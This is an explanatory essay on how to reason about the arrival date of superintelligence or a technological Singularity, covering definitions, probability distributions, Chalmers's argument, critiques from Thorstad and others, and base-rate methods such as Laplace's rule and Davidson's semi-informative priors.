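# How to Reason About When Superintelligence or a Singularity Might Arrive When Evidence Is Scarce

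## What is being predicted and why evidence is scarce

Superintelligence is artificial intelligence (AI) that is much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. The Singularity is a period of runaway technological change that would begin once machines smarter than humans set it off. Researchers disagree about whether they will come within a few years, much later or never, and many decisions, from a student's choice of career to a government's rules for AI companies, depend partly on the answer. Nobody has observed either one, so people estimate whether and when they will arrive from indirect evidence. They argue from general premises, look up how often comparable things have happened, extend measured trends, build mathematical models of AI research, and poll experts and experienced forecasters.

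### Superintelligence and the senses of Singularity

"Much better" doesn't specify how much. The *AI Futures Model* (2025), a mathematical model from the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI progress, sets the gap between a superintelligence and the best humans at twice the gap between the best humans and the median professional. Nobody has a scale that measures such gaps across all cognitive work, so the figure gives a rough magnitude and would not settle whether a particular system qualifies.

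Singularity is harder to define because writers have used the word for a mechanism, a limit on prediction and a stretch of a growth curve.

The mechanism comes from the statistician I. J. Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Good imagined a machine that far surpasses the cleverest human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one such activity, so the machine could design a better one. He expected an "intelligence explosion" to follow. The phrase now covers any accelerating AI progress caused by AI systems improving AI.

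The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge saw the appearance of minds greater than ours as the essence of the Singularity. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) called it a point where "our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". He allowed for routes other than AI, including computer networks that "wake up" and biological improvement of the human brain. He thought our ability to predict was limited for what happens after that point, but he still estimated when it would arrive. Largely from the steady improvement of computer hardware, he concluded that he would be surprised to see it before 2005 or after 2030.

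In *The Six Epochs*, the opening chapter of *The Singularity Is Near*, the inventor Ray Kurzweil (2005) defined the Singularity as a future period in which technology changes so fast that it irreversibly transforms human life. He estimated that the rate of technical change doubles every decade. He expected growth to look vertical to unenhanced humans before the middle of this century, although it would remain mathematically finite. A Singularity of this kind has no sharp date, because each doubling on an exponential curve takes as long as the one before, and the "knee" where the curve seems to turn upward depends on the scale of the chart. Kurzweil also made a separate claim about a capability, forecasting human-level machine intelligence by 2029. The publisher of his book *The Singularity is Nearer* still uses that forecast to introduce him.

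In a 2007 essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky pointed out that the modest versions of these ideas support one another, while the strong versions tend to conflict. For example, extending the trend in computer chips to 2099 assumes that progress will keep its pace after machines outthink people. An intelligence explosion would break that trend, and a strict reading of Vinge would rule out the prediction.

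Superintelligence could also arrive without an explosion. In some of the AI Futures Project's simulations, the step from fully automated AI research to superintelligence takes months. In others, the acceleration fades, and superintelligence arrives only after more computing power becomes available.

### Targets and stages

Most forecasts concern a milestone on the way to superintelligence. The most familiar is artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that performs most cognitive work at about human level, but forecasters define it differently. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) for the research organisation RAND, defines AGI as systems that can do most economically valuable work at or above human level. It also describes a definition that compares AI with a well-educated adult across ten cognitive domains,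 on which GPT-5, a 2025 model, scored 57 percent.

Surveys of AI researchers have used two further targets. High-level machine intelligence means that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Full automation of labour applies the same standard to whole occupations. In a 2023 survey, the median dates for the two were 2047 and 2116, and much of the gap comes from how the questions were worded.

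Forecasters who expect AI to speed up its own development prefer targets closer to that process. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, concentrate on the superhuman AI researcher (SAR), which arrives when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. They also forecast a more demanding target, top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI), which is better than top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. In November 2026 they all thought a SAR would probably arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown, and they gave TED-AI a 35 to 65 percent chance of arriving before 2028. Because of that condition, the forecast would not have failed if governments or companies paused development and 2027 passed without a SAR.

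All these thresholds are blurry. Forethought's essay *Broad Timelines* compares AGI to a cloud on a mountain and superintelligence to the clear air above it. The mist thickens and thins gradually, so hikers climbing through it cannot name the step at which they entered or left the cloud, but at some point they are clearly inside it and later they are clearly above it. The concepts are most useful from a distance and least useful near the thresholds. AI may already be at the edge of AGI, and an article in *Nature* in February 2026 argued that the best current systems qualify. Some researchers reject AGI as a target because they consider the idea incoherent.

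Even with a fixed definition, a date can refer to different moments. Sarma and colleagues distinguish three stages:

- A capability exists when the first system with that capability does, probably inside the company that developed it.
- Deployment comes when people build the capability into widely used products and workflows.
- Society begins to change when the effects on productivity, jobs, national security or relations between states become large enough to measure.

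The delay between stages can be long. After American factories began to adopt electricity, two to four decades passed before productivity rose across whole sectors. Software spreads faster. ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months of its launch, though signing up for a chatbot is a much smaller step than reorganising a factory. Very capable AI might also help deploy itself, so the historical delays are only a rough guide.

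Two forecasts with dates fifteen years apart can both be right if they predict different events. Suppose a computer scientist predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist predicts no major effect on employment until 2045. A company could have a working system in 2030 and spend some years on testing, legal approval and building enough computing capacity to sell it. Its customers could then take a decade to redesign jobs around it, so the employment figures might not change until 2045.

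Sorting out definitions does not remove all the disagreement. Sarma and colleagues note that people who have similar training, work in the same organisations and look at the same data often reach very different conclusions about timing.

### A timeline is a probability curve

In this field, a timeline is a probability distribution over the date when a stated level of AI arrives. Forecasters usually draw it as a cumulative curve, which shows for each year the probability that AI has reached that level by then. The curve never falls, and it need not reach 100 percent, since AI may never reach that level.

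Here is an invented example. At the end of 2026 a forecaster assigns these probabilities to the arrival of AGI:

| Year | Arrives by the end of the year | Arrives during the year | Chance during the year if it has not come before |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 2028 | 22% | 12% | 13% |
| 2029 | 32% | 10% | 13% |
| 2030 | 40% | 8% | 12% |
| 2031 | 46% | 6% | 10% |
| 2032 | 50% | 4% | 7% |

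The same forecaster gives a 70 percent chance by the end of 2040 and a 90 percent chance by the end of 2060. The remaining 10 percent covers later dates and the possibility that the event never happens.

The median is 2032, the year in which the cumulative probability reaches one half. The mode, or most likely single year, is 2028, yet the forecaster thinks it 78 percent likely that AGI will not have arrived by the end of that year. The tails, or unlikely extremes, are a 10 percent chance that AGI arrives within one year and a 10 percent chance that it has not arrived by the end of 2060. The 80 percent interval between them is 33 years wide.

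The last column gives the chance that AGI arrives in a given year if it has not arrived by that January. For 2029 it is 10 percentage points divided by the 78 that remain, or about 13 percent. The median therefore shifts as years pass without AGI, even when nothing else changes. If 2027 ends without AGI, 90 points remain, and the new median is the date when the original curve reaches 55 percent, which is the 10 points already ruled out plus half of the remaining 90. If the curve rises evenly between 2032 and 2040, that date falls in 2034.

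Real forecasts tend to have this lopsided shape, with a peak soon and a long tail to the right. Forethought's essay reproduces a forecast for TED-AI made earlier in 2026 by Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project. It peaked in 2028 with only a 27 percent chance of arrival by then, its median was 2030, and its 80 percent interval ran from 2027 to some time after 2050. The November forecast, which Kokotajlo co-wrote, has since replaced those numbers, but they illustrate how little a single year conveys. Most people who hear "2030" will take it to mean roughly 2029 to 2031.

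Confusing the mode with the median has already caused trouble. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes a detailed scenario in which AI becomes superhuman in 2027, and many news outlets reported it as a firm prediction. Kokotajlo and colleagues later added a note that 2027 had been their most likely year at publication and that their medians were somewhat later.

### Risk, uncertainty and deep uncertainty

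Probabilities can be based on very different kinds of knowledge. In roulette, the risk has known odds because the layout of the wheel fixes the chance of each number. An insurer faces ordinary uncertainty about how many houses will burn next year. It doesn't know the exact odds, but it can estimate them from decades of records using a widely accepted method.

Deep uncertainty means that people do not know, or cannot agree on, the right model, the probabilities or the value of the outcomes. All three apply to the arrival of superintelligence. Researchers disagree about the model, including whether automated research would accelerate itself or run into bottlenecks. They also assign widely different probabilities. Sarma and colleagues observe that a government official and a venture capitalist who accept the same forecast may still weigh the security risks against the benefits of innovation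 differently.

People can still write down numbers in such a situation, as the forecaster in the example did, but those numbers express degrees of belief. Another careful person may draw a different curve from the same evidence, and there is no accepted way to choose between the two.

Forecasters distinguish between an outside view, which is an estimate based on how similar cases have gone, and an inside view, which is based on the causes at work in the particular case. Someone who wants to know how long a kitchen renovation will take can use the outside view and ask how long other people's renovations took. Or they can use the inside view, listing the steps, from ordering cabinets to waiting for the electrician, and adding up the weeks. For AI, an outside view might start from the history of other ambitious technologies, while an inside view would look at chips, algorithms and the work of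 AI researchers.

The outside view often supplies a prior, the probability a person holds before considering a given piece of evidence. People who start from different priors usually end up close together if evidence is plentiful, but stay about as far apart as they began if there is little of it. Evidence about superintelligence is scarce, so arguments about it often depend on the priors people started with.

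Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the predicted events happen. Suppose a weather forecaster gives a 70 percent chance of rain on each of 100 days. If it rains on about 70 of them, the forecaster is well calibrated at that level. Checking this takes many forecasts with known results.

### What is missing

Researchers have plenty of data about present-day AI, including test scores, the computing power used in training, investment and the number of users. But they lack evidence that ties those quantities to the arrival of superintelligence.

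The event has no precedent, so there is no record of how much computing power it required or which warning signs came first. Researchers also disagree about which past events are similar enough to use instead. Vinge compared it to the rise of humankind. Electrification is another candidate, as are the agricultural and industrial revolutions, which some forecasters use as a yardstick for AI that would transform the world. Each comparison implies a different frequency and speed for such events, and nobody can tell which one is apt until the event happens.

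Neither superintelligence nor a singularity has arrived, so no forecast can be compared with an actual arrival date. Some forecasts, however, have passed their deadlines. In a passage that Vinge quotes, Good thought it "more probable than not" that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century. Nobody did, which counts against Good's date. But a single miss on a forecast that claimed only better-than-even odds is weak evidence about calibration, and it doesn't help determine which later date is right.

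Researchers can grade predictions about the steps toward superintelligence. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that progress on quantitative measures had run at roughly 65 percent of the pace in their scenario, a figure they later raised to about 75 percent. By November Lifland and colleagues judged that how much AI speeds up AI research was five months ahead of the scenario. Such grades test whether a forecaster understands the next year or two. A forecaster could do well on all of them and still be wrong about whether these steps lead to superintelligence.

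Some of the most relevant data are private. The best evidence on how much AI accelerates AI research is in company records, such as logs of code changes and internal measures of productivity. In autumn 2026 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, examined this question at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. For METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic shared a private version of its report and extensive other private data, but kept the right to redact what METR published. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. Full publication might not have settled the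 question, since much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Lifland and colleagues still name METR's work as the biggest single influence on their November forecast, so the redactions also limit how well outsiders can check that forecast.

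## Arguments from general premises

People with no access to company data and no earlier superintelligence to study can still start from premises that anyone can examine today, such as that designing machines is an intellectual task, and work out what follows if all of them are true. Anyone who rejects the conclusion has to say which premise is false or which step does not follow.

### Good's argument

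Good's argument for an intelligence explosion begins with a machine that surpasses every human at every intellectual activity. If people build one, it could, almost by definition, design better machines than they can. Good called the resulting explosion unquestionable, but he had shown only that a series of improvements could begin. The machine might take ten years to produce a successor only slightly better than itself, or nobody might ask it to design one.

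In an earlier essay, Good (1962) imagined building a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, then spending many times as much on one with the latent intelligence of a baby, and a small percentage more on a "baby Newton." People would educate the baby Newton and ask it to design a larger and more economical machine. This version of the argument also assumes that a brilliant mind costs little more to build than an ordinary one.

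Neither version contains a date. Good's forecast that people would build the first ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century was a separate guess, so its failure does not refute the rest of the argument.

### Chalmers's three premises

The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, rebuilt the argument so that critics could attack it piece by piece:

1. There will be AI at least as intelligent as an average human, before long.
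2. If there is, AI more intelligent than the most intelligent human will follow soon after.
3. If there is AI of that kind, superintelligence will follow soon after.

Every premise carries the condition "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their ability to create other intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war or a decision to ban the research. Chalmers also defined superintelligence as at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse, so someone could expect AI much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks and still reject his third premise.

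He gave two arguments for the first premise. First, the brain appears to be a machine, meaning a system whose parts obey laws, so engineers should eventually be able to simulate it closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. Second, evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who can plan, should be able to produce it faster.

J. R. Lucas and Roger Penrose denied that the brain is a machine of the relevant kind, arguing that human thought goes beyond what any algorithm can do. Chalmers replied that an artificial system need not be algorithmic either, and could use whatever physical process the brain uses. John Searle objected that a system could duplicate human behaviour without understanding anything. Searle may be right, but Chalmers measured intelligence by behaviour alone, and a system that behaves superintelligently would transform the world whether or not it understands.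 The evolutionary argument is also open to doubt, since evolution may have needed enormous luck or a history too complex to reproduce.

In 2010 the first premise was far from settled, and Chalmers admitted that every path to AI had proved surprisingly difficult. Now that some researchers argue that the best systems already qualify as AGI, the other two premises matter more.

The second premise depends on how people build the first human-level AI. Chalmers called a method extendible if people can easily improve it to get more intelligent systems. Ordinary reproduction creates human-level intelligence but is not extendible. Copying a brain is not extendible either, because a more exact copy is no more intelligent than the original. Machine learning probably is extendible, because developers can improve the learning algorithm or extend the training.

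A critic could answer that human intelligence happens to lie at or near a ceiling, but Chalmers thought it would be surprising if evolution had recently hit an upper limit. According to the *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018), one of the computer scientist Toby Walsh's objections in *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016) is that believers in an intelligence explosion treat the human level as a critical threshold without explaining why it should be special. This is a fair objection to the idea that progress must suddenly accelerate at that level, but it does not support the ceiling theory, which also treats the human level as special.

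Chalmers argued for the third premise by mathematical induction. If each system can create a successor that exceeds it by at least as much as it exceeded its own creator, the series eventually passes any level of intelligence, including superintelligence. This assumes what he called the proportionality thesis, that whenever intelligence rises, skill at designing intelligent systems rises in proportion.

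How far repeated improvement raises intelligence depends heavily on whether the gains shrink, and how quickly. If every generation is 10 percent more intelligent than the last, the 49th improvement brings intelligence past 100 times its starting level. If the gains instead halve each time, from 10 percent to 5, then 2.5, and so on, intelligence keeps rising forever but never gets more than about 21 percent above where it began.

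Chalmers considered diminishing returns perhaps the most serious structural obstacle, but he thought defeaters were a bigger threat overall, particularly a lack of motivation. People may decide not to build very intelligent systems, or those systems may decide not to build successors. When he discussed a possible government ban with cadets and staff at West Point, the American military academy, the consensus was that the United States would not try to prevent the research, because a foreign power might then build such systems first.

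### Diminishing returns and bottlenecks

In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad accepts for the sake of argument that AI may approach human intelligence. But he sees no good reason to expect that a sustained period of accelerating growth would then make AI orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average person.

Thorstad finds Chalmers's support for the proportionality thesis thin. Chalmers pointed out that a relatively small difference in design ability allowed Alan Turing to design a computer when an average person would have designed nothing important. Thorstad answers that this is a single observation from the beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available. He adds that Chalmers confuses intelligence with design ability, since many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than Turing but unable to design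 a computer. Both criticisms seem right, though they leave the thesis unsupported without showing that it is false.

Thorstad argues that this claim is probably false by comparing research with fishing in a pond. People catch the easy fish first, and each later catch takes longer. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of research (adjusted for inflation) yielded more than forty approved drugs in the United States, but by the 2000s it yielded less than one. Computer chips kept to Moore's law, the doubling of transistor counts about every two years, but the research effort behind each doubling grew eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014. Thorstad argues that AI systems doing research would face the same problem, because the difficulty comes from the subject, whoever studies it.

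The evidence for declining returns is strong, but progress might not slow, because the supply of researchers could grow too. There were about 21 doublings in those 43 years, so each took roughly 14 percent more effort than the one before. If AI systems did the research, each doubling of their ability might also double the amount of research they could do in a month. The next doubling would then need 14 percent more work but take only 57 percent as long as the last. If each doubling instead needed three times as much work as the one before, it would take 50 percent longer. Mathematical models of AI research use equations to relate the growth in research capacity to the growth in the work required.

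Whether the workforce would grow that way is disputed. *Rebooting the Singularity* (2025) is Kirk-Giannini and Davidson's reply to Thorstad and other critics. In an online discussion of the paper, Kirk-Giannini asked readers to imagine copying Ava, a talented engineer at a leading AI company. The copies would start with the same ideas but could retrain, whereas a company that keeps hiring people has to accept less and less able ones. A commenter replied that a company staffed only by Avas would have all of Ava's blind spots, and that science depends on disagreement between different minds. Past experience offers little help in settling this, because no one has ever employed copies of a person.

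Thorstad's next objection concerns bottlenecks. If engineers can speed up nine-tenths of a process without limit but not the remaining tenth, the whole process becomes at most ten times faster. AI research includes steps that are hard to speed up, such as building chip factories and power stations. This is a good argument against growth without limit, but Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, notes that a tenfold speedup would still fit a decade of progress at the human pace into every year. Superintelligence could therefore arrive quickly under such a bottleneck, even without a mathematical explosion in growth.

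Arguments from physical limits face a similar difficulty. Nobody disputes that the limits exist, but the argument must show that they would stop progress before superintelligence. The smallest transistors are only about ten times as wide as an atom, and new chip factories cost billions of dollars. These limits apply to one kind of chip, so they do not show that. Ord adds that progress could stall because a particular type of algorithm has reached its best performance, or because developers lack training data on some subjects. These limits are closer than the ultimate physical ones, but nobody knows how close.

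Thorstad also argues that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, meaning that people should start with a low prior for such fast growth. Past predictions give his argument some support. According to *Making AI Inevitable* (2025), the historian Henry Adams predicted in 1909 that technological progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. Thorstad cites a 1960 model in which the world's population became infinite in 2026. The model fitted earlier population data well, but population growth later slowed.

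Some versions of the singularity hypothesis are more extraordinary than others. Kirk-Giannini and Davidson distinguish between weak and strong versions, and argue that the weak version faces much weaker objections while being nearly as worrying for safety. *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?* similarly argues that the most extreme scenarios are highly improbable, but that self-improving AI could plausibly bring important changes in a short time. Thorstad's criticism is therefore much stronger against a sudden leap to godlike intelligence than against the claim that automated research could bring AI well past the best humans over some years.

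### Whether intelligence is one quantity

Claims about how fast intelligence will grow assume that it can be measured. Thorstad notes that the number of transistors on the best chips rose about 33 million times in fifty years, but few people would say computers became 33 million times more intelligent. In chess, Go, weather prediction and protein folding, exponential increases in computing power brought only linear gains in performance. If intelligence behaves the same way, exponential growth in intelligence would need impossibly fast growth in computing power.

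The chess result depends on the scale, however. Researchers rate chess programs with Elo scores, and Ord points out that an Elo score is essentially the logarithm of a player's strength, where strength determines the odds of winning. Every 400 points a program gains multiply its odds against a fixed opponent by ten, so progress that is linear in Elo is exponential in odds. Neither scale is obviously correct, so the chess data support neither side.

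Chalmers anticipated part of this problem. He conceded that for any measure on which his argument succeeds, there is almost certainly another, perhaps a logarithmic one, on which it fails. He therefore restricted the argument to measures that fit our intuitive judgements of intelligence, which is reasonable but vague.

He also offered a version that doesn't rely on general intelligence. It requires one ability, possibly programming, that lets systems with more of it create systems with even more. It also requires that other abilities people care about, such as doing science or making peace, improve with it. The doubt about intelligence then becomes a more practical question about which abilities improve together.

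An explosion in AI's programming ability could leave its other abilities behind. Developers can train AI on programming and mathematics by checking automatically whether an answer is right. Ord thinks performance may level off where no such check exists, however much computing power is available. A measure of ability can also become infinite without anything dramatic happening. If a system stops making mistakes on a set of tasks, its average time between failures is infinite, but it has only reached 100 percent on those tasks.

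### Predictable endpoints and unpredictable dates

Some writers believe that superintelligence is predictable in the same way as the melting of an ice cube in a glass of hot water. Anyone can predict that the ice will melt, even though nobody can predict where each molecule will go or the exact second the last of the ice will disappear.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI make this kind of distinction in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They think it is hard to predict when superintelligence will arrive, but much easier to predict that it would kill everyone if someone built it with anything like present methods. That endpoint depends on somebody building the system, and it would not follow from the three premises even if all of them were true, because none of them concerns a superintelligence's goals.

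General premises can also suggest that superintelligence will eventually arrive without indicating when. MIRI's *When Will AI Be Created?*, written in 2013, recounts a 2009 conversation between Yudkowsky and the computer scientist Scott Aaronson. Yudkowsky found it obvious that within one to ten decades people would build an AI able to improve itself until it became superintelligent. Aaronson agreed that the laws of physics allowed this and saw no reason in principle why it couldn't eventually happen, but he thought "a few thousand years" was a more reasonable time scale. They therefore disagreed about whether anyone then alive needed to prepare for it.

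If the chance of superintelligence arriving in any given year, assuming it has not already arrived, is always 1 percent, it will almost certainly arrive eventually, and the median wait is 69 years. If the yearly chance is 0.03 percent, its eventual arrival is still almost certain, but the median wait is about 2,300 years. Being certain that superintelligence will eventually arrive therefore gives someone no way to choose between these yearly chances.

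Certainty about the endpoint also requires that the yearly chance not shrink too quickly. If it starts at 10 percent and halves every year, perhaps because societies increasingly restrict the research, the total chance never exceeds about 19 percent. The melting of ice in hot water follows from physical laws and has been observed countless times, but no comparable law ensures that people will keep building more capable AI.

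Even when predicted advances do arrive, people can badly misjudge their order. MIRI retells a story about a lecture the mathematician David Hilbert gave in the early 1920s. He thought that everyone in the audience would probably live to see a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, that some would see a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, and that none would see a proof that a certain number built from the square root of 2 is transcendental. The transcendence proof came a few years later and Fermat's in 1994, but the Riemann hypothesis was still unproven when MIRI told the story in 2013.

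### Multiplying the premises

An argument with several premises can sound more convincing than it is. Suppose someone expects superintelligence by 2040 because investment will continue, AI will take over programming, it will then learn to choose good research projects, the extra research will outpace the growing difficulty of making progress, computing power will not run short, and nobody will stop the process. If each of these six steps has an 80 percent chance, given that the earlier ones have happened, the chance that all six happen is 0.8^6, or about 26 percent.

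| Chance of each step | Chance of all six |
|---|---|
| 70% | 12% |
| 80% | 26% |
| 90% | 53% |
| 95% | 74% |
| 99% | 94% |

A common error is to judge a conclusion likely because each premise is likely, without multiplying the probabilities. Chalmers's argument has only three premises, but if each has a probability of 80 percent, multiplying them gives 51 percent. His conclusion also requires that no defeater intervenes. If the probability of that is 80 percent, the figure falls to 41 percent.

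The opposite error is to split a claim into many artificial steps and give each a probability that is too low. Yudkowsky has called this the multiple-stage fallacy. For a letter to arrive, for example, someone has to collect it, sort it, load it onto a van, drive it to another city and so on. A person who divides the journey into ten steps and cautiously gives each one 90 percent will conclude that the letter has a 35 percent chance of arriving. If 99 percent of letters arrive, the average step must succeed about 99.9 percent of the time. Describing a process in more steps does not make its outcome less likely, so an estimate that falls whenever someone adds steps is suspect.

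The low figures often come from forgetting that each step's probability should assume the earlier steps succeeded. If AI has already taken over programming and learned to choose research projects, the optimists have been right about two steps, so the next one deserves more confidence than it did at the start. If the first of the six steps has an 80 percent chance and each later one has a 95 percent chance given the steps before it, the chance of completing all six is 62 percent. Success can also make a later step less likely. Very capable AI might frighten governments into stopping the research, the kind of defeater Chalmers considered most probable.

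The product is also the probability of only one route. Chalmers mentioned others, including improved human brains and a system that starts below human level but can improve itself. Suppose the six-step route has a 26 percent chance of succeeding by a given date and, if it fails, there is a 30 percent chance that some other route succeeds by then. The total chance is then about 48 percent.

Splitting a question into parts can still be useful. MIRI notes that many forecasting experts recommend it for very uncertain predictions, since people can often think more clearly about the parts than about the whole. A sensible check is to estimate the whole directly too, and to look for the reason if the two answers differ widely.

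### Possibilities, conditions and warning signs

General premises can support a good case that superintelligence is possible, and neither Aaronson nor Thorstad claims that physics rules it out. Such premises can also support conditional claims, such as the claim that progress will accelerate if AI takes over the research and its output grows faster than the difficulty of the problems.

General premises alone don't determine dates. Chalmers stipulated that "before long" meant within centuries and "soon after" meant within decades, but his argument would work just as well with millennia. He said he would be surprised by human-level AI within three decades but thought it more likely than not before 2100. He based these estimates on his reading of the history of AI and his view that software was the main obstacle.

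A 1985 argument by the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff gives a schedule for progress after AI reaches human level, but no date for reaching that level. He considered what would happen if AI took over the work of making computers faster. If computing speed doubles after two years of work, a figure that comes from a measured trend, AIs running on the faster computers would need only one year for the next doubling, then six months, then three. The intervals add up to four years, by which time speed would be infinite. Ord considers it very unlikely that the time needed for each round of improvement can shrink towards zero, since designing a better training process takes months and developing a new way to make chips can take decades.

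For the same reason, Ord suggests that AI companies might have to report how long each round takes. The other disputed premises are also worth tracking, for example by measuring whether each advance needs more research than the last one made possible, and whether abilities that are hard to grade improve along with programming. These measurements would be evidence, but confirming or ruling out an intelligence explosion would also require strong assumptions about growth beyond the measured range.

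A warning sign can also fail because the premise behind it is false. In 1976 Good wrote that a chess program of grandmaster strength would bring people "within an ace of" ultraintelligence. IBM's Deep Blue reached the level of the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997 but could do little except play chess.

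## Estimates from base rates

General premises cannot show whether the yearly chance of superintelligence is closer to 1 percent or to 0.03 percent. A base rate, meaning how often something has happened in similar cases, lets people estimate that chance even when they know almost nothing about how AI works. The calculation can start from the single fact that researchers have been trying to build AGI since the Dartmouth workshop of 1956, the usual starting date for the field, and have not yet succeeded.

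### Laplace's rule of succession

The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace asked how confident someone should be that the sun will rise tomorrow if they know only that it has risen every day so far. He assumed that the sun has a fixed but unknown probability of rising each day, and that every value from 0 to 1 is equally likely before the first observation. These assumptions avoid the 100 percent estimate that comes from dividing sunrises by days, which is far too confident after three days.

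The same method works for AGI. Let *p* be the unknown chance that a year of research produces it. For a known *p*, the chance of *n* failed years in a row is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Averaging this over all values of *p* from 0 to 1 gives 1/(*n* + 1). So before the research began, the chance of 70 failed years was 1/71, and the chance of 80 was 1/81. If the first 70 years have failed, the chance that the next ten will fail too is 1/81 divided by 1/71, or 71/81. The chance of success within those ten years is therefore 10/81, about 12 percent.

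For a single year, the calculation gives Laplace's rule of succession. After *n* failures and no successes, the next attempt has a 1/(*n* + 2) chance of succeeding. With 70 failures that is 1/72, or 1.4 percent.

The 70 failures are the years from 1957 through 2026. The count holds for superintelligence, but anyone who thinks that the best current systems already qualify as AGI will reject it for AGI.

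### Why the starting assumption dominates

Laplace's rule implies that AGI had a 50 percent chance of arriving in the first year after Dartmouth and a 91 percent chance of arriving within ten years. If each attempt lasts a month instead of a year, the ten-year figure rises to 99 percent. These figures are absurd, because anyone in 1956 could have known that ambitious research projects rarely succeed in their first year. Tom Davidson of Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving, pointed out this problem in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (2021) and used it as the starting point for a better method.

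The remedy is to choose a more sensible chance for the first year, 1/*N*. Small values of *p* then get more weight than large ones, in proportion to (1 − *p*)^(*N* − 2). After *n* failed years, the chance of success in the next year is 1/(*N* + *n*), and the chance of success within *m* further years is:

1 − (*N* − 1 + *n*)/(*N* − 1 + *n* + *m*)

Setting *N* to 2 gives Laplace's rule again. *N* also has a simple meaning, since the chance of success within the first *N* − 1 years is 50 percent. Here are the results for several values of *N*:

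| Chance in the first year | Chance in the first ten years | Chance in 2027, after 70 failures | Chance from 2027 to 2036 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 91% | 1/72 | 12% |
| 1/50 | 17% | 1/120 | 7.8% |
| 1/100 | 9.2% | 1/170 | 5.6% |
| 1/300 | 3.2% | 1/370 | 2.6% |
| 1/1000 | 1.0% | 1/1070 | 0.9% |

Seventy years of failure lower the optimist's estimate of the yearly chance of success, in the top row, from 1/2 to 1/72. The sceptic in the bottom row already expected failure, so the estimate there falls only from 1/1000 to 1/1070. The forecasts in the last column differ mainly because they start from different assumptions.

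This weakens the common argument that AGI must be far away because people have been trying to build it for so long. The record of failure is a good reason to reject the high probabilities that Laplace's rule gives for the first years of research. But a forecast of 1 percent for the next decade depends almost entirely on believing, before the research began, that AGI would probably take many centuries.

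The opposite mistake is to ignore what people know about similar cases. Davidson imagines someone guessing that a month-old building will probably stand for about another month, because it has stood for one so far. Most buildings last much longer, and this knowledge should count for far more than the building's short history.

### Davidson's estimate

To choose *N*, Davidson looked at four groups of cases:

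- **Ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build.** He listed 11 successes, which took a median of 75 years. The list leaves out failures, so he adjusted for that and arrived at a cautious estimate of 1/300, with 1/50 as an optimistic one and 1/3000 as a lower limit.
- **Technologies that scientific fields were trying to build in 2020.** If the method gave every one of them a high chance, it would predict an implausible flood of breakthroughs. This suggested a first-year chance below 1/100.
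- **Technologies that transformed work and society.** Assuming there had been two in history, and giving more weight to years of rapid technical progress, he put the chance below 1/130.
- **Notable mathematical conjectures.** In any given year, mathematicians had resolved about one in 170 of those still open.

Davidson considered all these arguments fairly weak. He settled on 1/300, with a range from 1/1000 to 1/100. He defined AGI as a program that could do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. Counting 64 years without success up to 2020, he estimated a 4 percent chance of AGI by the end of 2036.

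That figure gives every year equal weight, although far more people work on AI now than in 1960. Davidson therefore counted research instead of years, treating each 1 percent increase in the total research ever done on AI as one attempt. He set the chance per attempt so that a field growing at 4.3 percent a year, the long-run average for American research, would get the same forecast as before. AI research was growing at about 11 percent a year, so each year contained more attempts, and the estimate rose to 8 percent.

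In another version, each 1 percent increase in the computing power used for the largest AI system counted as an attempt. Davidson expected computing to become about a hundred times cheaper by 2036. He expected the most expensive training run, which cost about $4.6 million in 2020, to cost between $100 million and $100 billion by then. The resulting probability was 15 percent, partly because he also gave substantial weight to a later starting date.

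| What counts as an attempt | Low estimate by 2036 | Central estimate | High estimate | High estimate, counting from 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A calendar year | 1% | 4% | 9% | 12% |
| 1% more research | 2% | 8% | 15% | 25% |
| 1% more computing power | 2% | 15% | 22% | 28% |

The starting date matters because it determines how many years of failure to count. Davidson considered 2000 because computing power comparable to the brain's first became affordable around then. He also considered 5000 BC, because people have arguably always tried to automate their work. Counting every year since then equally would cut the 4 percent to about 0.2 percent, but technology advanced so slowly in ancient times that those years should count for much less. When he weighted years by the pace of change, he got about 3 percent. The starting date is even less clear for superintelligence. If serious attempts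 began only when AI approached human ability, there have been only a few years of failure, and the forecast depends almost entirely on *N*.

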